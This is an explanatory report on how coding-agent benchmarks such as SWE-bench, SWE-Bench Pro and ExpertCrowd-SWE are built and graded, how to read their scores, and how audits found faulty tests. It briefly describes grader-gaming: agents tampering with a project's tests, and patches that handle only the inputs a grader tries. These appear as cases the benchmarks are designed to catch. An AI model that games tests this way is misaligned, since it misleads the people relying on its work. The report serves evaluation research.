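# Coding-agent benchmarks: what their scores measure and how to read them for real projects

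## How a coding-agent benchmark works

A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code through tools, over many steps, to carry out a request such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. A coding-agent benchmark is a fixed set of software tasks with an automatic grader, so different agents can attempt the same work under the same rules. The usual score is the resolve rate, the percentage of tasks on which an agent's change passes all the required tests. Model developers publish these scores with their releases, and practitioners use them to choose between models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes both practices for one widely used benchmark.

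Most coding-agent benchmarks follow a method that *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced. It builds tasks from GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code. Users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. Developers propose changes to the code in pull requests, which a maintainer either merges (accepts) or sends back. A merged pull request that closes an issue provides most of what a benchmark task needs: a request, the code before the change, a solution that the maintainers accepted, and often accompanying tests.

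### The parts of a task

Each task starts from a repository (a project's whole codebase) at the commit (saved version) just before the historical fix. The code runs in a container, a sealed software environment with the right language version and libraries, so anyone can run it under the same conditions. The agent also gets a task description, which explains what to change. In SWE-bench, this is the text of the issue.

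A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness. The model only produces text, so the harness, which is the software around it, supplies its prompts and tools, runs its commands, returns the results and stops it at a set limit of steps or cost. A benchmark score therefore belongs to the model and harness together. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument against leaderboards that credit the model alone.

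The grader hides the remaining parts, the gold patch and the tests, from the agent (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). A patch is a file that records which lines to add and remove, and the gold patch is the human-written change that originally solved the task. It shows that the task has a solution the tests accept. The hidden tests decide whether the agent's change passes, and nobody compares the agent's patch with the gold patch line by line.

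Dan and colleagues define a task as sound if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. Both requirements are hard to meet because a developer usually writes tests to confirm one particular fix, and a benchmark reuses them to grade fixes that the developer did not anticipate.

### Two kinds of test

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents an issue from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, as an example of a good task. A user reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the input `"(2*x)/(x-1)"`. The hidden test calls `kernS` on that same input and checks that it returns the correct algebraic expression. The test fails on the old code, because the function crashes, and passes on the repaired code. Benchmark builders call this a fail-to-pass test, and the grader treats the issue as fixed if it passes.

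Pass-to-pass tests succeed on the old code and must still succeed after the change. They guard against an agent that repairs `kernS` but breaks something else. Jimenez and colleagues report that the median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. So often only one test checks whether the agent did what the user wanted, while many more check that existing behaviour still works. In the SymPy case, the new assertion accepts any correct repair, but it would also accept a patch that handled this one input and still crashed on similar ones.

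### One run, from issue to verdict

Jimenez and colleagues describe a full run on a task from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation from code. According to the issue, a Sphinx extension formats the heading "Other Parameters" incorrectly when a setting called `napoleon_use_param` is on. The issue includes code to reproduce the error and a pointer to the suspect lines.

The model was SWE-Llama, an open model that the team had trained further for this kind of work. It was not yet an agent. It received the issue, some instructions and the full text of the files that the gold patch edits, about 1,560 lines in all, and wrote a patch in one go. An agent in 2026 would get the issue and the repository, find the files itself, and run code before settling on a change. The grading that follows is much the same in either case:

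1. The grading script resets the repository to the frozen commit, then activates the matching environment and installs the project.
2. It adds the hidden tests to the codebase.
3. It applies the model's patch. If the patch is malformed, the script tries once to repair the formatting; after a second failure the task scores zero.
4. It runs the test files and turns the log into a pass or fail for each test.
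5. It checks those results against the task's lists of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. A missing result counts as a failure.

SWE-Llama edited the right function in the right file, but its code behaved as though the setting were always on. The gold patch checks the setting first. One test generates documentation with the setting off and compares the output with the expected text. That test failed, so the verdict was "not resolved".

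Partial success earns no credit. Jimenez and colleagues sort patches into six outcomes, including patches that pass every fail-to-pass test but break existing behaviour, and patches that have no effect. Both score zero, although a developer could perhaps finish the first kind in a few minutes and would discard the second. A resolve rate therefore doesn't show differences that matter to whoever reviews the work.

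### SWE-bench, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

For the original SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 11,407 that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each fix, and dropped every candidate that would not install or had no fail-to-pass test, meaning one that failed before the fix and passed after it. They also tried to remove candidates whose tests called functions introduced by the fix, since no solver could guess the names. This left 2,294 tasks. The procedure needs little human labour, but no one had read each issue to check whether someone unfamiliar with the project could solve it.

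In 2024, OpenAI, the company behind the GPT models, worked with 93 Python developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers independently rated how clear each issue was and whether its tests would reject valid solutions. A severe rating from any one of them was enough to remove a task, and 68.3% of the tasks were removed. One of these came from a question about an ignored setting in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. Its hidden test required a deprecation warning with the exact wording developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not see. OpenAI selected the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from those that remained, keeping as many of the longer ones as possible. The screening made the verdicts fairer, but it also removed underspecified requests, which leave out something needed to tell the wanted result from other reasonable ones. Such requests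 are common in real work.

For SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built at the data company Scale AI, people rewrote vague requests (Deng, Da and colleagues, *SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). Each description has a problem statement and a list of requirements based on the tests. Where the tests expect particular class or function names, an interface section lists them. These descriptions can be long. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, a rival benchmark with conversational requests, reproduces a SWE-bench Pro instruction of 6,008 characters for contrast.

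Deng and colleagues also excluded trivial edits because they wanted larger changes. They tried to reduce contamination, which is a model's exposure during training to a benchmark's tasks or solutions. For the public and held-out sets, they chose projects under copyleft licences, which oblige anyone who distributes modified code to share it on the same terms. They expected model developers to avoid training on such code. They also bought codebases from startups and kept those private.

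| | SWE-bench | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| Tasks | 2,294 | 500 | 1,865 |
| Repositories | 12 | the same 12; nearly half the tasks from Django, a web framework | 41, with at most 100 tasks from each |
| Task description | original issue | original issue, unclear ones removed | rewritten, with requirements and interface |
| Size of the work | on average 33 lines in 1.7 files | about 90% of tasks under an hour for an experienced engineer | on average 107 lines in 4.1 files |
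| Access | public | public | 731 public, 858 held out, 276 commercial |

Scores are still reported under all three names in late 2026. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting Verified scores, and recommended Pro. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of Pro tasks were broken. In October, Dan and colleagues released SWE-Bench Pro V2, a revision of the public part with 642 tasks and a separately reported Hard split of 51. Another group has published its own repaired version, SWE-Bench Pro Verified. A score labelled only "SWE-bench Pro" may come from any of these versions, so readers need to know which one was used before comparing two scores.

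### Terminal-Bench and the expert-written sets

Terminal-Bench extends the format beyond GitHub issues to command-line work in many domains, including software engineering. According to Gorinova and colleagues, each task consists of an English instruction, a sandboxed computer and hidden tests, and the agent has to inspect files, run commands, edit code or configuration and recover from its own mistakes.

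Newer sets replace old pull requests with changes written for the benchmark, so no public solution exists when the tasks first appear. DeepSWE has 113 such tasks from 91 repositories, with tests written from the task description rather than inherited from a fix. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, each entry on the DeepSWE leaderboard (version 1.1 in November 2026) reflects four runs through the full set. FrontierSWE contains a small number of very large, open-ended problems. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, November 2026), practising engineers wrote 100 change requests for codebases they know. The median request is 148 words long, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines.

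The ExpertCrowd-SWE leaderboard score measures partial credit over weighted criteria, not the share of tasks fully solved (the resolve rate). Graders cap the score when a solution fails an essential criterion, and on some tasks they give zero for violations such as tampering with the project's own tests. Four of the seven models that Vrdoljak and colleagues ran scored between 32% and 40% but earned full credit on fewer than 4% of their runs. Reading a 40% score as "solves four tasks in ten" would therefore overstate the model's success rate by a factor of ten or more.

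### What one wants to know and what the tests measure

People who look up a score usually want to know whether the agent can do their work, but the score measures whether certain tests passed, on certain tasks, with a certain harness. Gorinova and colleagues use two terms from social science to describe this difference. The construct is what one wants to know about, and the operationalisation is the procedure that stands in for it. A gap between the two does not make the score worthless. Brand and Denain judged in 2025 that near-perfect scores on Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium issues in Python repositories on their own. They did not extend this claim to software engineering as a whole, and they warned that these projects were probably in the models' training data.

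Part of the gap comes from the grading. Vrdoljak and colleagues told their task authors to review solutions as a maintainer would review a pull request and ask "would you merge it?" This means considering scope, test quality and ease of maintenance as well as correct behaviour. Jimenez and colleagues had acknowledged in 2023 that tests alone were insufficient, because the models' code was often less thorough, efficient or readable than a human's.

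What a score measures also depends on the choice of tasks. *SLR-Eval* (Hamblin, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 26 software-engineering benchmarks that accompanied 39 flagship model releases between October 2025 and October 2026. In 24 of them, the agent receives a specification that the benchmark treats as correct and complete. Those scores therefore don't measure how well an agent decides what to build, which is a large part of the work in some projects.

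### Calibration

Because benchmark tasks differ from work on a real project, a public score serves here as a reference point for setting expectations and checking one's own measurements. A team can run the same agent on the same benchmark and compare its result with the published score, much as one checks a thermometer in melting ice, which is at 0 °C. A large difference suggests a problem with the team's setup, but a match doesn't show how well the agent will do on the team's own project.

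A team can use a public benchmark the same way, by running a known model with the harness and settings behind a published score and comparing the results. A result far below the published one points to a fault in the team's setup, perhaps a missing library or too short a time limit. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, did this for its own leaderboard. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how it reproduced the figures that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4, using OpenAI's Codex harness. Vrdoljak and colleagues apply the idea to each grader, checking it against two known scores instead of one. The reference solution must score exactly 1 and the untouched repository exactly 0.

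A benchmark is a less stable reference point than the melting point of ice, because maintainers revise its tasks and new models may have seen the answers.

Machine-learning researchers also call a model "calibrated" when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. An agent can resolve few or many tasks whether or not it is calibrated in this sense. From here on, this report uses "calibration" only in the thermometer sense.

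This report uses the example of a team that maintains a ten-year-old billing system and has to choose between two coding agents. One has the higher resolve rate on SWE-Bench Pro V2; the other is cheaper, and a colleague who tried it liked its changes. The team wants to know which agent will produce more changes that its reviewers would merge, and how much correction those changes will need, when requests are as brief as the ones its members write. The scores can help the team judge whether both agents merit a trial and whether the trial's measurements are sound. But because none of the published tasks come from the billing system, the team will need results from its own code to choose between the agents.

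## What public benchmark scores can tell you

Before choosing an agent, the billing team can use public scores to learn whether an agent can find and fix a well-described fault in code it has not worked on before, whether one candidate is much stronger than the other, how fast agents are improving, and whether the latest version got worse at anything. The scores aren't enough to decide which agent to adopt, but they do allow fair comparisons, which need tasks that stay the same while the agent changes. The team's own work doesn't provide such tasks, because its engineers fix each bug only once.

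### Why the tasks have to be shared

A benchmark tests an agent on many tasks, usually from several projects, so one lucky success has little effect on the score. If an agent fixes a single rounding error in a billing system on its first attempt, for example, the error may have been easy to find, or the engineer who reported it may have named the right file. Each benchmark task also has a known solution, so if the tests are sound, a failure means the agent didn't solve a task that can be solved.

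Such a score supports only a narrow claim. Brand and Denain of Epoch AI call the Verified tasks a somewhat biased subset of real coding, because someone has described each issue clearly. A low score should concern the billing team, since an agent that struggles with clear requests will probably struggle with brief ones too. A high score suggests that the agent can handle clear requests, but the benchmark doesn't test brief ones.

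Comparing agents requires shared tasks because difficulty varies so much. If one team's agent completes 70% of its requests and another team's completes 50%, the second team may still have the better agent and be giving it harder work. Comparisons over time also need fixed tasks. SWE-bench Verified has the same tasks in 2026 as in 2024, so a rising score can't come from easier work, but it can come from better models, better harnesses or memorised answers.

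A shared set of tasks also reveals regressions, which a higher average can hide. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent model-testing firm, compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of long office-style projects. Astra rated higher overall and for the quality of its analysis, but lower for presentation, where Sol still led every other model tested. The same can happen with code. Anyone who keeps the result for each task can list the tasks that the old version solved and the new one fails. This checks an agent for regressions the way pass-to-pass tests check a codebase.

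### ExpertCrowd-SWE: a recent comparison in detail

ExpertCrowd-SWE, from November 2026, is a good example of how much a shared set of tasks can reveal about differences between models. Its 100 tasks come from 87 projects in 11 programming languages, ranging from database engines to compilers. Thirty-nine engineers from Toptal, a company that connects freelancers with clients, contributed, and 17 of them wrote the tasks in the final set. Almost all the tasks require new changes to public open-source code. One exception uses its author's own payments pipeline, which is about as close as the set comes to the billing system.

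Vrdoljak and colleagues told the engineers to describe what they wanted but not how to do it, and to make the tasks hard through the reasoning they require rather than by withholding facts. A task could depend on an unwritten project convention only if an agent could discover it in the repository. So an agent is meant to be able to recover the details these short requests leave out.

Each author also wrote the grader, a weighted list of criteria with a median of ten per task. Nearly all of them are automatic checks of how the software behaves. Before release, every grader had to give full marks to the reference solution and zero to both the untouched repository and a change that only added comments. Nearly half the tasks came with further patches to test the grader:

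- On 35 tasks, an alternative correct solution had to pass. This catches graders that accept only the author's own approach.
- On 42 tasks, a lazy patch that did little or nothing had to score low.
- On 30 tasks, an adversarial patch had to fail. Some of these edited the tests, and others handled only the inputs that the grader would try.

These checks go further than running the old tests before and after a fix, though they are more thorough on some tasks than on others. A senior engineer reviewed every task, but on the other 65, the author's solution is the only correct patch that the grader had to accept.

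Seven models attempted each task five times in the same harness, which gave each model tools like those its developer provides. One model had no valid run on one task, leaving 3,495 scored runs. The average score in the table includes partial credit, while the other columns count only complete solutions.

| Model | Average score | Runs with full credit | Tasks fully solved at least once in five runs | Tasks fully solved in all five runs |
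|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (Alibaba) | 33.5% | 1.0% | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 32.5% | 3.0% | 9 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 32.2% | 1.0% | 4 | 0 |

To find out which gaps are real, Vrdoljak and colleagues took the difference between two models' scores on each task and averaged those differences. They repeated the calculation on 2,000 random resamples of the tasks to get a 95% interval for the lead. If the interval includes zero, a different but equally reasonable choice of tasks might have reversed the order.

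Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 3.6 points, with an interval from −1.4 to +9.7, so the test does not show which is better. Both are clearly ahead of Fable 5.1, which trails Opus 5.5 by 20.8 points. Fable 5.1 leads Gemini 3.8 Flash by 6.5 points (interval 1.6 to 10.5), and Gemini leads Qwen 3.8 Max by 6.5 (3.0 to 11.0). The last three models are indistinguishable. Pairing the results by task makes these comparisons more precise because it removes the variation caused by some tasks being much harder than others.

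The two leaders tie overall but differ widely on some individual tasks. On 14 tasks their scores are at least 40 points apart, with Opus 5.5 ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra on six. Opus 5.5 fully solved more tasks at least once, but GPT-6 Astra had more tasks that it fully solved on every attempt. That is a reason to prefer Opus 5.5 if a team can generate several attempts and check each one, or GPT-6 Astra if the first attempt needs to be right.

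A model that leads another by 35 points on average can still score lower on individual tasks. On a task about cancelling jobs in Asynq, a background-job library, Opus 5.5 scored zero on all five runs, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, second from the bottom of the table, averaged 75.6%. Vrdoljak and colleagues give this as their clearest case of a must-pass rule catching behaviour that ordinary tests would reward.

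The absolute scores need more careful reading than the gaps between them. Vrdoljak and colleagues selected the final tasks because they were difficult for the most capable models available. A score of 67% on such a set doesn't estimate how an agent would do on a normal week's requests, many of which would be easier. Selection can also affect how the models rank. The researchers tried out their tasks on Claude Opus 5, an earlier model. If those trials influenced which tasks they kept, the set probably has a disproportionate number of tasks that are hard for Claude models, and the results may slightly understate those models' ability.

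### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

No single benchmark covers every model or stays useful for long. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many of them, using a method that educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which predicts a model's score on a benchmark from three numbers:

`expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))`

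Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. As capability rises, the expected score follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve that is steep in the middle and flat near 0% and 100%. The slope sets how steep the middle is.

Epoch compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

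| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Capability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A ten-point gain in capability adds 20 percentage points to the score on the first benchmark and 47 on the second. So a larger increase in a benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean a larger increase in capability.

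Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by fitting them to the observed scores. Two models that were never run on the same benchmark can still get comparable numbers if other models' results connect their benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models are meaningful. Epoch reports that the highest value has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through intermediate steps before they answer) appeared. At that rate, three points represent between two and three months of progress.

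A similar formula works for single tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* analysis fits one to 36,289 pass-or-fail results from 68 systems, estimating an ability for each system and a difficulty for each task. The lab held back a fifth of the results and used the rest to predict them. Given one pass and one failure from the held-back results, the fitted formula assigns the pass the higher probability about 85% of the time. This is good evidence that much of the variation in results depends on the system's ability and the task's difficulty. But the held-back results involve systems and tasks that also appear in the rest of the data, and nobody has such a difficulty estimate for a new request in the billing system.

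### A separate index for software engineering

A single capability number is a poor guide when a model is unusually good or bad at one kind of work, so Epoch AI also publishes an index for software engineering. As *Domain-specific ECI* explains, this index keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but re-estimates each model's capability using only its scores on software benchmarks. A model needs at least two such scores. If its software value is higher than its general one, it does better on software than its results elsewhere would suggest.

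The leading models rank differently on the general and software indexes. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports general scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but software scores of 164 for Astra and 167 for Fable 5.1. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same strength in software engineering in most generations of Claude. In November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall on a separate benchmark of eleven professional fields, but judged it bad at software engineering.

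But ExpertCrowd-SWE ranks the same two models in the opposite order. GPT-6 Astra beats Fable 5.1 by 17.2 points, with an interval from 11.8 to 22.1, so the choice of tasks within that benchmark is unlikely to explain the lead. The software index combines several benchmarks with different tasks and harnesses, while ExpertCrowd-SWE uses one harness and deliberately hard requests. Either difference could explain the reversal, and the published results don't show which one does. It makes sense for the billing team to keep both models as candidates and check which benchmark's tasks are closer to its own work.

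The index has other limits. Its values can shift when Epoch adds results, even for a model whose own scores have not changed. By late October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave Fable 5.1 a general value of 166. The software index can't show whether models are improving faster at software than at mathematics, because Epoch scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace. Developers can also train towards popular benchmarks, which would inflate the index along with the scores. A high value also does not guarantee good work in a particular workplace. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither of the two models then at the top of the index met Epoch's standard for its own employees.

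### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that they barely separate systems. Verified reached this point in about two years. According to *SLR-Eval*, the best resolve rate rose from 4.4% to 79.2% by December 2025 and to 97% by September 2026. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

The last few points carry so little information because the logistic curve flattens near 100%. Its steepness at a score *s*, written as a fraction, is the benchmark's slope multiplied by *s*(1 − *s*). The value of *s*(1 − *s*) is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.029 at 97%, roughly a ninth as much. A model improvement just large enough to raise a score from 50% to 60% would raise a score of 97% only to 98%. On the 500 tasks of Verified, that is 5 more solved tasks instead of 50, and a few faulty tests or a little luck could hide a gain of 5.

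The same formula changes how the history of Verified looks. Turned around, it gives a model's capability from its score:

`slope × (capability − difficulty) = ln(score / (1 − score))`

The right-hand side is −3.1 at a score of 4.4%, 1.3 at 79.2% and 3.5 at 97%. The first gain was 75 percentage points and the second only 18, but on the capability scale the second was nearly half as large as the first. Progress in 2026 was therefore faster than the flattening scores suggest. These figures are rough, because a small error in a score near the top changes the estimate a lot and memorised answers would also count as capability. Brand and Denain estimated in 2025 that 5% to 10% of Verified tasks were invalid, so part of the final gain may have little to do with ability.

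The usual remedy is a harder benchmark. When Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025, Deng and colleagues found that the same four models led as on Verified, but with much lower scores. OpenAI reports that frontier models then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% on the 731 public tasks in eight months. At 80%, the curve is still almost two-thirds as steep as at its steepest point, so Pro was losing sensitivity but was not yet saturated. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation because of the broken tasks, not because of saturation.

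Scores can also be close together on a benchmark that isn't saturated. The top two models on ExpertCrowd-SWE and the Gemini and DeepSeek models all score about 72% on DeepSWE, within 0.9 points of one another, but their ExpertCrowd-SWE scores span 34.8 points. Vrdoljak and colleagues take this as a sign that their benchmark detects differences that others miss, though they call the comparison indicative because the tasks, harness and scoring all differ. However, the logistic curve still has about four-fifths of its maximum steepness at 72%, and the Stanford lab lists DeepSWE as unsaturated. Partial credit isn't the main cause of the wider spread on ExpertCrowd-SWE either, since Opus 5.5 earned full credit on 26.6% of its runs there and DeepSeek on 3.0%. The two benchmarks seem to give conflicting measures of how good DeepSeek's model is, and a team considering it should want to know why before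 relying on either score.

Benchmark designers can delay saturation by mixing easy and hard tasks, but *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard separates models near that level very well and all others badly. Varying the difficulty covers a larger range of models, but fewer tasks apply to any one level, so the results there are noisier. Choosing tasks that current models find hard, as Vrdoljak and colleagues did, makes the benchmark best at separating today's leading models, though better models will eventually move beyond that range.

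To compare agents, it makes sense to use a benchmark on which they score well away from both 0% and 100%. Epoch's index, for example, includes a model only if at least four of the model's scores fall between 10% and 90%. A saturated benchmark can still separate cheaper, weaker agents that have not reached the top, and a team can use it to check its own setup. If an agent has a published score of 97% on Verified but gets 85% on the team's machines, it has failed about 60 more tasks than in the published run, which suggests a problem with the setup.

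### Questions to put to a public score

| Question | Can a public score answer it? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent fix a clearly described fault in an unfamiliar repository? | Yes | Sound tasks that the model has not memorised |
| Is one agent much stronger than another on this kind of task? | Yes | The same tasks and comparable settings |
| Are agents getting better at this kind of task? | Yes, until the benchmark saturates | An unchanged set of tasks |
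| Has a new version got worse at something? | Yes, for skills the benchmark covers | Results for each task, and an unchanged harness |
| Which of two closely matched agents is better? | Partly | Error bars, and the mix of tasks |
| Which model is best at software engineering overall? | Partly | Which benchmarks one counts |
| What share of our requests will the agent complete? | No | The team's own code and requests |
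| Would our reviewers merge its changes? | No | The project's conventions and its reviewers |
| Will it work out what a brief request leaves unsaid? | No, if the benchmark supplies complete descriptions | How the team's members write their requests |

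## Checking the tasks for faulty tests and memorised answers

The billing team has a resolve rate on SWE-Bench Pro V2 for each of its two candidates. Before relying on those rates, the team needs to know whether the tasks are sound. A hidden test may reject a correct change or accept a wrong one, and a model may pass because it saw the fix during training. Anyone can check a public benchmark's task descriptions, gold patches and tests for these faults. OpenAI has audited SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and its methods are a good starting point for a smaller check.

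### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, to find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

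The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of these 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 problems (35.5% of the 138), the tests enforce details of the original fix that the task description does not mention, so they reject many correct solutions. In another 26 (18.8%), the tests check functionality that the description leaves out. The other seven have assorted faults.

The task pylint-4551 has a test that is too strict. Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, includes a program called pyreverse that draws class diagrams. A user reports that pyreverse ignores type hints, which specify what type a value should have, and wants the diagram to show `a : String` for the line `def __init__(self, a: str = None)`. The developer who fixed this added a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by that name, which appears nowhere in the issue. An agent could make pyreverse draw the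 right diagram with a differently named helper, or with none, and the test file would still stop with an import error before checking anything. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to filter out such tasks when they built SWE-bench, but neither their filter nor the human review of 2024 removed this one.

In sympy-18199, the description covers only part of what the tests check. The SymPy function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers *x* whose *n*th power leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. The issue reports that the function misses the solution 0 when *p* divides *a*, as in `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`. The original pull request also closed two other issues and extended the function to values of *p* that are not prime, and the tests cover all of these changes. In OpenAI's runs, models often added the missing solution correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

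A reader can find both faults without running any code, by checking whether the tests import names that appear in neither the description nor the old code, and whether the original pull request closed more issues than the description covers.

The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that o3 had trouble with. Faulty tests are one cause of such trouble, so the rate for all 500 problems is probably much lower. Even if the 362 unaudited problems had no faults, the rate would be 16.4% (82 of 500), well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated in 2025. An audit of failures will also rarely find tests that accept wrong solutions, because those tests produce passes.

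### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In its July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI screened all 731 public tasks for undeserved passes and failures. An automated filter checked each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews.

In one review, AI agents investigated each task inside its own repository and environment. They could run the tests, read nearby code and study how earlier attempts had failed, which helped them distinguish task descriptions that lacked necessary information from those whose gaps an engineer could fill by reading the codebase. After several independent passes, a researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. The review classified 200 tasks as broken, 27.4% of the benchmark.

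In the other review, five experienced engineers examined each task. They first formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the gold patch, and only then looked at the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's own estimate of about 30% lies between the two counts. Most of the faults were of four kinds:

| Fault | What is wrong | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
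| Overly strict tests | They enforce implementation details that the description does not give | Correct changes fail |
| Underspecified description | It omits requirements that the tests enforce and an agent could not reasonably infer | Changes that do what the description says fail |
| Low-coverage tests | They check too little of the requested feature | Incomplete changes pass |
| Misleading description | It points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Agents that follow it fail |

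The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. The engineers chose this as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, while the agent review did so for only 4.1%, or about 30 tasks. To notice low coverage, a reviewer has to think of a wrong solution that would pass the tests. A team that uses an AI agent to audit its tasks should therefore check by hand for tests that are too lenient.

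Neither count covers the whole benchmark, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag. Reviewers may also be quicker to find fault with a task they know was flagged. And OpenAI has a stake in the result, because its model trails a competitor's on Pro. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 58.6% and Mythos 5 at 80.3%. But Dan and colleagues later found enough faults to release a repaired version, V2, so OpenAI is not the only source for the broad finding.

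After the audit, OpenAI withdrew its advice to use Pro and called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for evaluation. It explained that contributors and maintainers often settle the details of a change in a long discussion, so the issue, the merged code and the tests do not always form a self-contained exercise. The same reasoning applies to any benchmark made from old pull requests.

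Gorinova and colleagues object more broadly that tests based on one reference solution also encode its design, such as which functions exist and what arguments they take. This is fair only if the task description leaves the agent no real choice about the design, and developers often want an agent to make such choices. The researchers propose tests that accept several designs, such as property tests, which check that a general rule holds for many inputs. If a benchmark keeps a single reference solution, they want it to specify which of the solution's behaviours are required and which are incidental.

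### Passing patches that behave differently from the gold patch

A wrong patch that passes the tests gives an auditor no error message to investigate, unlike a failure. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) searched for such patches on SWE-bench Verified. They examined passing patches from three coding tools: CodeStory (62.2% resolve rate), Learn-by-interact (60.2%) and OpenHands (53.0%).

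SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so it can miss a patch that breaks something other files test. Wang and colleagues first ran all of each project's test files on the patches that had passed. An average of 7.8% failed, which lowered the three resolve rates by an average of 4.5 percentage points. In one case, CodeStory wrote code to store session data for the web framework Django in an older format. The code passed the benchmark's tests but failed another of Django's own tests, apparently because the existing decoding function could not read the result.

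To find errors that the developers' tests miss, the researchers built a tool called PatchDiff. It uses differential testing, which means running two versions of a program on the same input and looking for different results. PatchDiff works in four steps:

1. It finds functions that either patch affects and that the project's existing tests call directly.
2. It gives a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other.
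3. It has the model repair tests that fail with both patches.
4. It runs each remaining test 20 times with each patch, to discard tests whose results vary by chance.

PatchDiff found a difference from the gold patch in 29.6% of the passing patches.

In the task sympy-22714, for example, SymPy crashes with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted" when a user switches off automatic evaluation and creates a point with the coordinates 1 and 2. This happens because a safety check treats every coordinate as imaginary when evaluation is off. The gold patch corrects the check so that it rejects only coordinates with an imaginary part. CodeStory's patch skips the check when evaluation is off. Both patches stop the crash and pass the hidden tests. PatchDiff generated a test that tries to create a point with an imaginary coordinate. SymPy correctly rejects the point with the gold patch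 but creates it with CodeStory's patch. A similar patch to a billing system might stop a false warning about negative totals by removing the check for them.

A patch can behave differently from the gold patch and still be correct. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and found that 22 (28.6%) were certainly incorrect and 4 were correct. They could not decide about the other 51 (66.2%) because the issues did not give enough detail. For instance, one issue in the plotting library Matplotlib was about an error when saving a figure. CodeStory's patch leaves the figure without its `canvas` attribute after reloading, while the gold patch keeps it available. Resolving the issue only requires stopping the error, so either patch could be acceptable.

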